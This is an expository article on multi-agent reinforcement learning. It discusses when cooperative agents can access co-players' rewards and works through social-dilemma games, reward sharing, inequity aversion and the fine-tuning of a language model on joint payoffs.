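# Privileged access to co-players' rewards in prosocial multi-agent reinforcement learning

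## What it means for one agent to read another's reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error how to act in it. Each agent receives a number called a *reward* at each step, and its learning algorithm adjusts its behavior to increase that reward over time. Researchers who want agents to cooperate often build in a *social preference*, which makes part of each agent's objective depend on how well the others are doing. The simplest measure of how well another agent is doing is its reward. This is readily available in a simulator, which already computes every agent's reward. Outside the simulator, an agent can watch another agent move or brake, but no sensor detects the other's reward. *Privileged access* means access to information that the simulator supplies and that an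 agent could not get by observing the world.

The standard model is the Markov game, described in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). The environment has a state $s$. At each step all $N$ agents choose actions, and their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state. Agent $i$ receives a reward $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which depends on everyone's actions but goes only to agent $i$. An agent usually sees only its own observation rather than the whole state, for instance a square window of the map around its position. A game is cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, competitive if their rewards always sum to zero, and *mixed-motive* if their interests partly agree and partly conflict. An agent's *co-players* are the other agents in the game.

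An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to actions. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a little below one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an apple eaten a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one eaten now. Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates future return. The difference between an action's outcome and the critic's estimate is the action's *advantage*. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, works this way.

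In *independent learning*, each agent runs such an algorithm alone, on its own observations and reward, and treats its co-players as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the co-players are learning too. Independent learning requires no access to co-players' private information, so it would be the obvious choice if it produced cooperation.

### Three games in which selfish learners fail

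*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules of two of the games that recur in this field. Both are grid worlds with five players, each of whom sees a 15-by-15 window.

In *Cleanup*, a player gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple. The apples grow in a field, at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a river elsewhere on the map. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability one half, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode starts at that level, so somebody has to clean the river before anyone can get a reward. Cleaning itself gives no reward, and the players who stayed in the field get to the new apples first.

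In *Harvest*, apples are worth 1 and there is no river. The probability that an empty cell regrows an apple depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it: 0.05 per step for three or more, 0.02 for two, 0.005 for one, and zero for none. A cell in a dense patch therefore refills after about 20 steps on average, a cell with one apple nearby after about 200, and a stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Players in both games also carry a *fining beam*. A hit takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, so a player can punish a greedy neighbour at little loss to itself, but the group's total falls by 51.

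*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Escape Room*, a minimal version of the problem. A player who leaves through a door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if $M$ of the $N$ players pull a lever. Those who pull it lose 1 each and stay inside. If too few pull it, everyone who changed position loses 1. The best possible total is 9 for two players when one must pull the lever, and 8 for three players when two must. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a milder variant in which only pulling the lever is penalized and at least half the group must pull it. The best total is then $10(N-M)-M$, or 17 for five players with $M=3$.

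All three are *sequential social dilemmas*, games played over many steps in which selfish policies benefit each individual but leave the group worse off. Hughes and colleagues define this precisely by comparing average payoffs. Universal cooperation must give a higher average payoff than universal defection and than being the lone cooperator among defectors. Defecting must also give a higher average payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or both.

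The failure is clearest in Escape Room, where pulling the lever earns an agent −1 whatever the others do and staying put earns 0. A learner that counts only its own reward therefore has no reason to pull it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, independent learners either stayed where they started or rushed to a closed door, and their *collective return*, the sum of all agents' returns, was negative.

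In the two apple games, a selfish policy fails partly because its harm comes later and falls on others. Eating the last apple of a Harvest patch gives an immediate reward of 1, while the loss of the patch is spread over the whole group and the rest of the episode. In Cleanup, an agent that tries cleaning may see no benefit at all. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of these games, reports that at least three agents had to clean before apples grew on its map. It also compares the same PPO learner on each game when every agent is trained on its own reward and when all are trained on the group's total. In Cleanup, the mean return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward. On an open Harvest map, it was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the common reward. Because the algorithm, maps and observations stayed the same, the whole difference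 came from whose rewards the learners read.

### Where the reward enters, and what happens without it

Suppose a car maker trains a driving policy in simulated traffic and wants its cars to let others merge. The most direct place to put the other cars' rewards is the training objective. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i = r_i + w \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

where $w$ sets how much the others count. (Some social preferences compare rewards instead of adding them, and smooth them over time first, since players earn at different moments.)

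With the Escape Room payoffs of Mohamed and colleagues, the extra term can change a player's best choice. In a five-player game, two players are at the lever, two are at the door, and a third puller is needed to open it. If the fifth player stays put, the door remains shut, and that player gets 0 while the other four average −0.5. If the fifth player pulls, it gets −1 and the others average 4.5. Pulling is the better choice when $5w > 1$, so any weight above 0.2 is enough. If the co-players' rewards are private during training, the learner cannot compute the term that $w$ multiplies, so it compares only −1 with 0.

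A designer may need those rewards only during training, though. Much of the field uses *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which agents learn with information that they will not have later and then act alone. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this training as typically taking place in a simulator. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition of the term and uses it to cover anything used in learning that is unavailable at execution. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ takes only agent $i$'s own observation, while the critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which the finished agent does not use, may take the full state and everyone's actions.

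Co-players' rewards can also be used only during training. With this *training-time access*, the rewards shape the policy's weights, but the trained policy doesn't need them as input. Once a carmaker freezes a driving policy and sells the car, the network can still turn camera images into steering and braking, even if every other car on the road comes from a rival. It may not cooperate well with those cars, because a frozen policy has habits that suited the co-players it trained with and cannot revise them. The benchmark in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) allows access to co-players' rewards in training but withholds them in its tests.

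Centralised training does not necessarily involve reading other agents' rewards. Researchers developed most of these methods for cooperative games, where the question does not arise because the team shares one reward. Amato adds that the approach can extend to mixed settings, depending on what information one assumes the agents observe. A critic can receive every agent's observations and actions without receiving their rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, for example, agents receive each other's observations and actions during training, but not each other's rewards, critics or network parameters.

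An agent can also gain access to co-players' rewards through their critics. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic per agent on that agent's own rewards, then lets each policy learn from all of the critics. Agent $i$'s update adds up every agent's advantage divided by that agent's expected return, with weight 1 on its own term and weight $\alpha$ on each of the others. The division gives a gain more weight when it goes to a worse-off player. In a seven-player Cleanup with short episodes of 100 steps, groups with $\alpha = 1$ ended near 120 apples an episode, against about 40 for groups trained on the plain sum. This result comes from one game, and the method has no convergence proof. Because each critic is trained on its agent's rewards, reading a co-player's critic amounts to reading its rewards indirectly. If rewards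 are private during training, the other agents' critics are unavailable too, and agent $i$'s update keeps only its own term. After training, the policies don't need this access, since each acts on its own 11-by-11 view.

A policy has *execution-time access* when the policy itself takes co-players' rewards as an input. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe a smoothed record of every player's rewards at each step, so the network needs this record for every action. If that network drove a car among rival cars, the other cars' rewards would be missing from its input. An engineer could fill the gap with zeros, but in training a zero meant that a player had earned nothing lately, so the policy would respond to each passing car as though that car were doing badly.

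Finally, an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs its objective again. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, studied this problem for single agents whose new environment provides no reward. They trained each policy on its reward and also on a side task that needs no reward, such as working out which action led from one camera image to the next. After deployment, they continued training on the side task alone, which improved results in 31 of 36 environments. However, this training adapts how the policy processes images, so it would not teach a car how much a delay hurts the driver behind.

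A social learner that still receives its own reward but not its co-players' rewards loses only part of its objective, which may be worse than losing all of it. Software that requires the full $u_i$ will stop with an error, but software that skips the missing term will keep training with $w = 0$. A considerate car would then be trained on the selfish objective under which the Cleanup agents of Guo and colleagues earned nothing. How fast its good behaviour would erode is an empirical question, but training would push in that direction without raising an error.

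### The number and the rule behind it

A *realised reward* is the number a co-player actually received at a given step. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to every situation and action, including those that never happen. Having one does not give an agent the other. From a log of realised rewards, an agent driving a car may learn that a rival's car received −3 at some moment, but not what the rival would have received if the agent had braked. The agent could calculate that from the rival's reward function, but it can use the function to work out realised rewards only for events it can see.

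In Cleanup the reward function is effectively known, because whoever eats an apple gets a reward of 1. An agent can therefore work out a co-player's reward without the simulator if it sees the co-player eat, but not if the co-player is outside its observation window. So a method may withhold every realised reward and still rely heavily on the assumption that all agents value the same things equally. Mohamed and colleagues test that assumption by making an apple worth 2 to two of five Cleanup agents. If one of the other three estimates their rewards from its own, it gets the wrong value even when it sees them eat.

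Not seeing a reward is also a different problem from not seeing part of the world. Work on *monitored* decision processes studies single-agent tasks whose reward the agent cannot always see. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer sees any. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with partial observability, where the agent's view of the state is incomplete, and classes a task whose rewards are never observable as hopeless. A rival car's rewards are hidden from an observer in much the same way. Better cameras would show the observer more of the road but not those rewards. The observer could use what the cameras show to estimate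 the rewards, provided it had some idea of the other car's reward function.

### Who may read whose reward

If one operator owns every agent, letting them read each other's rewards is legitimate and raises no privacy concern. A company that runs all the robots in a warehouse wrote their reward functions, and it can pool the rewards in training or transmit them between robots at work, although cost and unreliable radio links might make this harder.

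Access to other agents' rewards is hard to assume in traffic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes centralised training as the dominant model and lists autonomous vehicles among its uses, but grants that it may be infeasible where privacy is critical or the system is fully distributed. Mohamed and colleagues point out that vehicles from different makers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Yang and colleagues note that self-interested parties may refuse to train on a global reward. Even Hughes and colleagues, whose agents compare everyone's rewards, note in an appendix that privacy may make the collective reward unavailable in realistic environments.

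A car maker can still simulate its competitors' cars and read the simulated cars' rewards, since it wrote those rewards itself, and the resulting policy will run on a real road. But the rewards are the maker's guesses about what competitors' cars are designed to optimize, so the cooperation it trains is only as good as those guesses. Guesses about human drivers have even less basis, because a competitor's engineers at least wrote down an objective somewhere, whereas a person has no stored reward that anyone could disclose.

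## Training agents on the sum of everyone's rewards

Adding a partner's reward to an agent's objective might benefit even an owner who controls only that agent and cares only about what it earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this idea with an agent that learns from

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

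where $R_i$ is its own reward, $R_j$ is its partner's reward, and $\alpha$ is its level of prosociality. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 1$ ignores its own reward. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ maximises half the sum of the two rewards, which comes to the same thing as maximising the sum.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two players simultaneously choose between hunting a stag and foraging. If both hunt, each gets $h$. A player who forages gets $c$ if the other hunts and $m$ if the other also forages. A player who hunts alone is gored by the stag and gets $g$. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the game a *generalised Stag Hunt* whenever $h > c \geq m > g$. Hunting together is then best for both players, and neither gains by switching to foraging. Foraging together is also stable, because a player who switches to hunting alone gets $g$ instead of $m$. The only obstacle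 to cooperation is doubt about what the other player will do.

Take $h = 2$, $c = m = 1$ and $g = -2$, and suppose a player believes that its partner will hunt with probability $p$. For a selfish player, hunting is worth $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average and foraging is worth 1, so hunting is the better choice when $p$ is at least 0.75. Now set $\alpha = 0.5$. Hunting together still counts as 2 and foraging together as 1, but an outcome with one hunter and one forager counts as $(-2 + 1)/2 = -0.5$, whichever of them is the hunter. Hunting alone looks less bad than before because the partner at least gets its mushrooms, and foraging looks worse because the partner may be out there with the stag. Hunting is now worth $2p - 0.5(1-p)$ and foraging $-0.5p + (1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.375$, half the old threshold. In general the threshold is

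$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - \alpha(c-g)}{h + m - g - c}$$

and it falls as $\alpha$ rises.

The paper's theorem is about the *basin of attraction* of joint hunting, meaning the set of starting beliefs from which learning leads there. In the model, each player makes the best choice given its belief about the other, then shifts that belief toward what the other did. Two players who both start above their thresholds will hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident. According to the theorem, this basin grows with either player's $\alpha$, and at some level of $\alpha$, joint hunting becomes the only stable end point even if the partner is selfish.

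Suppose starting beliefs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two selfish players both start above 0.75 in 6% of cases and both start below it in 56%. If one of them has $\alpha = 0.5$, both start above their own thresholds in 16% of cases and below them in 28%. If both have $\alpha = 0.5$, the figures are 39% and 14%. In the remaining cases, one player starts above its threshold and the other below, and the result depends on how fast each revises its belief.

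In the proof, the level of $\alpha$ that guarantees joint hunting is $(m-g)/(c-g)$. This equals 1 in the example, so only a player that gives no weight to its own reward would hunt whatever it believed the other player would do. With $h=3$, $c=2$, $m=1$ and $g=0$, the level falls to 0.5.

If $R_j$ is private, a learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps only $0.5R_i$. Its payoffs are then 1, 0.5 and −1 instead of 2, 1 and −2. Halving every payoff doesn't change their relative sizes, so the threshold goes back to 0.75.

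In a Stag Hunt, the learner needs its partner's reward, $R_j$, to reach cooperation but can keep cooperating without it. Once a pair has settled on hunting, a selfish player that expects its partner to hunt also expects to earn 2 by hunting and 1 by switching, so further training on its own reward gives it no reason to stop. Cooperation in Cleanup is harder to sustain without $R_j$, because an agent that cleans the river would earn more by leaving the job to others.

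The theorem is meant for an owner who cannot change how the partner learns, yet it oddly requires the owner's agent to read the partner's reward at every step of training.

### Where one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea on pairs of neural and simpler learners, using $\alpha = 0$ or $0.5$. They advise against values above 0.5, because an agent close to $\alpha = 1$ may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair. At 0.5 or below, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total reward rises.

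In the two-player matrix game, with $h = 2$ and $c = m = 1$, selfish pairs settled on foraging more often as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Making one player prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed that the players would hunt together.

With five players, the effect of making one player prosocial depended on who was connected to whom. Each player chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. On a star-shaped network, where four players were each connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When everyone was connected to everyone else, a single prosocial player had little influence.

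Prosociality failed altogether in the *weak-link game*. Five players each choose an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5, and player $i$ receives $A\min_j(e_j) - e_i$, so the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. Players coordinated poorly on the highest effort even when the multiplier $A$ was large and all of them were prosocial. The payoff formula suggests that this is because a player who is not the weakest link helps nobody by working harder, so adding the others' rewards to its own gives it no extra incentive.

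The remaining experiments used games played over many steps, in which neural networks learned from images of the board. In the *Markov Stag Hunt*, two agents move around a 5-by-5 grid. An agent gets 1 for picking a plant. If both agents step on the stag together, each gets 5, but an agent that steps on it alone loses $g$. In Harvest (not the apple game of the same name), a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt.

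Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what untrained agents experience by chance. An agent moving at random in Harvest will often pick a mature plant, and if one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. The stag, by contrast, chases whichever agent is nearest. That agent tends to step on it alone, gets gored, and learns to keep away. Adding its partner's reward does not prevent this. When both agents were prosocial they did better, since each also had a reason to save the other from being gored. In a version where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt even at fairly large penalties, because they were unlikely to catch it together by accident.

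In *Escalation*, two agents earn 1 each for every step they take together along a lit path. If one leaves the path, the other receives a penalty proportional to the length of the streak. *Escalation Pong* applies the same idea to the Atari game. Both players earn 1 each time either hits the ball, and when one misses, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally. Payoffs in both games rose smoothly with prosociality and fell smoothly with risk, because a pair can cooperate for slightly longer without switching to an entirely different strategy.

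All these games involve only training-time access, since the finished networks take in just the board or the screen.

### Training every agent on the total

When each agent adds the others' rewards to its own at full weight, all agents learn from the same number, the collective return. This is the standard way to turn a mixed-motive game into a cooperative one. Guo and colleagues found that this method outperformed own-reward training in Cleanup and Harvest, and the advantage extended to all nine SocialJax games. The researchers also tried intermediate weights. In the table, a weight of 0.5 means a co-player's reward counts half as much as the agent's own.

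| Game | 0 (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, an agent can dig up iron alone or join others to dig up gold, which earns each of them a larger reward. In Coins, picking up a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward. In Gift Refinement, a token grows in value when its owner gives it away. Agents needed the full common reward in Gift Refinement and on the open Harvest map. In Coop Mining, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly all the benefit. In Cleanup, the common reward led to little more than half the return that agents achieved at a weight of 0.5.

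One reason is that the total contains little information about an agent's own actions. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, their sum has seven times the variance of one agent's reward. An agent that eats an apple gets the same reward as one wandering at the far end of the map. Learning which actions helped (the *credit assignment* problem) therefore takes many more samples. Peysakhovich and Lerer had already listed this among the drawbacks of prosocial rewards, since in most environments an agent has only a weak influence on others' rewards.

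A related fault appears even in teams with no conflict of interest. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named it the *lazy agent* problem. Suppose one agent has learned to do something useful while another is still experimenting. The second agent's attempts get in the way and lower the total reward, so that agent learns to do nothing. It also receives *spurious rewards*, which come from events it could not see. To remedy this, Sunehag and colleagues estimate the team's future return as a sum of separate terms, one per agent, each computed from what that agent observes. The network learns this division from the total reward alone, without data on which agent earned what.

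Training on the sum requires less information than access to every individual reward, but someone still has to supply the total. With two players, each can subtract its own reward from the total to get the other's, so neither reward stays private. Training on the sum also doesn't reliably solve social dilemmas. Guo and colleagues found that value decomposition beat own-reward training in Coins and Harvest but did poorly in harder games. They attribute this to the method simply adding terms, which cannot represent how one agent's action changes the value of another agent's action.

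Xu and colleagues trained groups of seven agents on the plain sum of rewards in Cleanup. Only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient of apples eaten was close to 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone eats equally and 0.86 is the maximum for seven players. A group with the right number of full-time cleaners could still do very well, but these groups also ate the fewest apples in total.

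The fairer objective needs at least as much access as the sum does, because its critics use every co-player's rewards. Giving others full weight worked badly in this method too. The PPO version did best at $\alpha = 0.7$ and worst at $\alpha = 1$.

### Selfish partners

An agent that maximises the total reward is easy to exploit. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector receives 4 while the cooperator receives 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the total by 2. An agent trained on the sum will therefore cooperate with a partner that always defects, receiving 0 each time while the partner receives 4.

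Guo and colleagues put agents trained on the common reward into groups with agents trained on their own rewards. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely reduced what the others earned. The cooperators had learned to leave apples in each patch so that it would regrow, and the selfish agent ate the last ones. In Cleanup, once enough cooperators were cleaning, another agent earned more by harvesting than by helping them clean.

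In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied a game in which two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent's reward depends on how much it values each item. These values are hidden from the other agent during play and redrawn every game, and both agents get nothing if they fail to agree. Selfish agents were trained on their own reward, and prosocial agents on the sum of both rewards. Some pairs could also send each other strings of symbols with no fixed meaning.

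Prosocial pairs with this channel obtained 99% of the greatest possible joint reward, against 75% for selfish pairs. Communication does not explain the whole gap, since prosocial pairs reached 95% without it. A separate network that read the messages of prosocial pairs could infer the second agent's hidden values with 81% accuracy, compared with 25% for selfish pairs and 20% for guessing. The prosocial agents had learned to tell each other the hidden values that the simulator had used to compute their joint reward in training, so they no longer depended on the simulator for that information.

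This openness worked only between agents with the same aim. Cao and colleagues also trained a selfish agent in a community of ten agents, half of them prosocial, then tested it against the prosocial ones. When it moved first and could exchange only proposals, it earned 82% of its maximum possible reward. With name tags that let it tell its partners apart, it earned 100%. A prosocial agent has little defence against a partner that demands everything, because refusing leaves both with nothing, while accepting adds the partner's reward to the total.

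Agents trained on collective return also performed poorly with unfamiliar partners in the Melting Pot tests. This problem is separate from the privacy objection that Hughes and colleagues raised.

### How much reward agents must share

The intermediate weights in SocialJax come from a scheme called *reward exchange*. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ learns from

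$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

At $s = 1$ every agent is selfish, and at $s = 1/n$ every agent receives an equal share of the total reward. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest $s$ at which agents still prefer to cooperate, which they call the game's *self-interest level*.

For example, in a simple public goods game, five players each have a dollar, and every dollar paid into a common fund is doubled and split equally among them. A player who contributes a dollar gets only 40 cents back, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Under reward exchange, the contributor bears a share $s$ of its 60-cent loss and receives $(1-s)/4$ of the others' combined gain of $1.60, which nets it $0.4 - s$ dollars. Contributing therefore pays if players keep less than 40% of their rewards, so the self-interest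 level is 0.4.

Grid games do not allow such a calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They first trained each agent only on its own reward, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but larger groups depleted them. They then lowered $s$ in stages, starting from these selfish policies so that agents would have to unlearn selfish behaviour in order to cooperate. They repeated this with five random seeds.

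In Harvest, the group's total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping less brought no further improvement. In Cleanup, the total rose from 3,646 at 33% to 4,613 at 25%, then levelled off or fell slightly. Agents therefore had to give away most of their reward, about 71% in Harvest and 75% in Cleanup, before they stopped behaving selfishly. But this was split among six co-players, so each received only about an eighth of an agent's reward. In Cleanup, an agent that keeps 25% gets 0.25 for its own apple and 0.125 for a co-player's, so it gives a co-player's reward half the weight of its own.

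That is also the weight at which Guo and colleagues had their best results in Cleanup. The two studies disagree about Harvest. A self-interest level of 29% corresponds to a weight of 0.4, but in Guo and colleagues' open Harvest game, a weight of 0.5 gave only two-thirds of the return under the common reward. The studies use different maps, training schedules and criteria for what counts as good enough. A measured self-interest level therefore depends on how the agents learn the game as well as on the game itself.

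A third game that Willis and colleagues tried, *Externality Mushrooms*, supports this reading. Sharing rewards did not help there, even though the game appears to set private gain against the common good. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone eventually benefits the eater as well. Agents trained in groups that gradually grew learned this from their own rewards, but agents trained without that preparation did not. Agents can therefore seem to need others' rewards when they have actually failed to learn how their actions affect their own rewards in the distant future.

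Willis and colleagues also trained new groups without the gradual schedule, starting from agents that had only played alone. In both Harvest and Cleanup, groups trained at the self-interest level outperformed those trained on an equal share of the total reward. Keeping more of one's own reward probably makes credit assignment easier and reduces the incentive to idle. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly.

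In one Cleanup group, an agent became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples, so its only learning signal was its share of the other agents' rewards. If those rewards became private, its objective would be zero at every step, and it would learn to leave the river the first time it ate an apple. Actually transferring a share of the rewards to the cleaner would avoid this, because that share would become part of its own reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a fixed part of their profits in this way. Each nation would still need a trustworthy account of what the others had caught.

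### Language models fine-tuned on joint payoffs

The same objective can be used to train a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to fine-tune the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model. The model reads a description of the game and answers with one of two symbols, which stand for cooperating and defecting. Under the reward they call *utilitarian*, the model receives the sum of both players' payoffs for each answer.

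This is also training-time access. Tennant and colleagues found that some of the strategies learned this way carried over to other two-player matrix games. Fine-tuning on moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from its own payoffs. Presumably, a model later trained only on its own payoffs could likewise lose the cooperative strategy.

How far the learned behaviour extends is less certain. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games closely resembled the training game and that training was long, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned a general principle or a habit of answering such prompts. The objection is fair, because cooperation in a second payoff matrix is very little evidence of how a model would divide a budget or negotiate a contract, where nobody lists the other party's payoffs.

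Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs to be observable, or at least possible to estimate. Their other moral reward is *deontological*, meaning that it follows a rule about actions and ignores their consequences. It penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated on the previous move, so a trainer needs to see only the players' actions to apply it.

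## Inequity-averse agents that compare everyone's recent rewards

An agent trained on the sum of all rewards is indifferent to who receives them. Many people are not, and in 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for how such people weigh a set of payoffs. Player $i$ starts with its own payoff and subtracts two penalties:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

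The first penalty, for *disadvantageous* inequity, grows as others get further ahead of the player, and the second, for *advantageous* inequity, grows as the player gets further ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ because most people mind being behind more than being ahead, though later evidence is mixed.

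### From single payoffs to reward traces

The formula assumes that everyone's payoff arrives at the same moment, but in an apple game payoffs arrive at different times. Suppose two players take turns, so that each eats an apple every second step. If they compare rewards step by step, each is one apple behind half the time, even though neither is worse off overall. Now suppose that one player eats every second step and the other never eats. The player that never eats is also one apple behind half the time, so its envy penalty is the same as when they took turns.

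Hughes and colleagues fixed this by comparing *reward traces*, which are fading running sums of each player's recent rewards:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[\alpha\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) + \beta\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0)\right]$$

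The last term of the equation has a misprint in both the published version and the preprint, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Both write agent $i$'s trace with the subscript $j$. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which uses the same method as a baseline, has the correct form.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, multiplies the old trace by 0.975 at each step, so an apple's contribution halves about every 27 steps. If two players eat an apple on alternate steps, both have traces of about 20, and the gap between them is about half an apple. If one of them never eats, its trace is about 20 lower than the other's at every step.

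### An eater, a cleaner and a missing trace

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. In a five-player game of Cleanup, for example, one player might have been cleaning the river and have a trace of 0, while the other four have been eating apples and each have a trace of 4. At Wang and colleagues' decay rate, a trace of 4 means eating about one apple every ten steps.

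The cleaner is 4 behind each of four players, so its envy penalty is $\frac{5}{4} \times 16 = 20$. Cleaning earns no reward, so its learning signal is −20. An eater is level with three players and 4 ahead of the cleaner, so its guilt penalty is $\frac{0.05}{4} \times 4 = 0.05$. Its learning signal is 0.95 on a step when it eats and −0.05 on any other step. The cleaner's penalty is 400 times an eater's, even though the eaters benefit from its work. The cleaner can reduce its penalty by going to eat or by fining the eaters.

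The eater's small penalty recurs at every step until the trace fades. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decay of 0.975, an agent that is already ahead of all four co-players and eats one more apple adds $0.05/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.975) \approx 1.44$ to its discounted future penalties, which is more than the apple's reward. If only one co-player is behind, the added penalty is a quarter of that, or 0.36, and the agent still gains by eating. The guilt penalty therefore exceeds the apple's reward only when the agent is ahead of at least three of the four co-players.

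If the co-players' rewards are private and the software treats the missing traces as zero, an eater with a trace of 4 appears to be 4 ahead of everyone, including the three players who have eaten just as much. Its guilt penalty is $\frac{0.05}{4} \times 16 = 0.2$, four times the correct value. The cleaner, whose own trace is 0, appears to be level with everyone, so its penalty drops from 20 to 0.

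For any agent with a positive trace, the envy term disappears and the guilt term becomes $\beta e_i$, which penalizes the agent's own recent reward regardless of how the others are doing. Each apple earns 1 but brings a penalty of 1.44, so the agent would do best to stop eating, even if everyone else is full. The penalty is smaller when the trace fades faster. With the $\lambda = 0.95$ that Yang and colleagues used when they reimplemented the method, it is about 0.73 per apple, and eating would still be worthwhile.

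### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on each game and compared them with selfish agents that used the same actor-critic algorithm. The two penalties worked in different games.

In Cleanup, groups made up entirely of guilt-averse agents achieved a high collective return, with two of the five agents eventually cleaning large amounts of waste regularly. Guilt had to be common in the group for this to happen. Envy brought no improvement. Hughes and colleagues argue that cleaning is the fastest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it creates apples for others to eat. An envious agent can fine others that don't clean, but this doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

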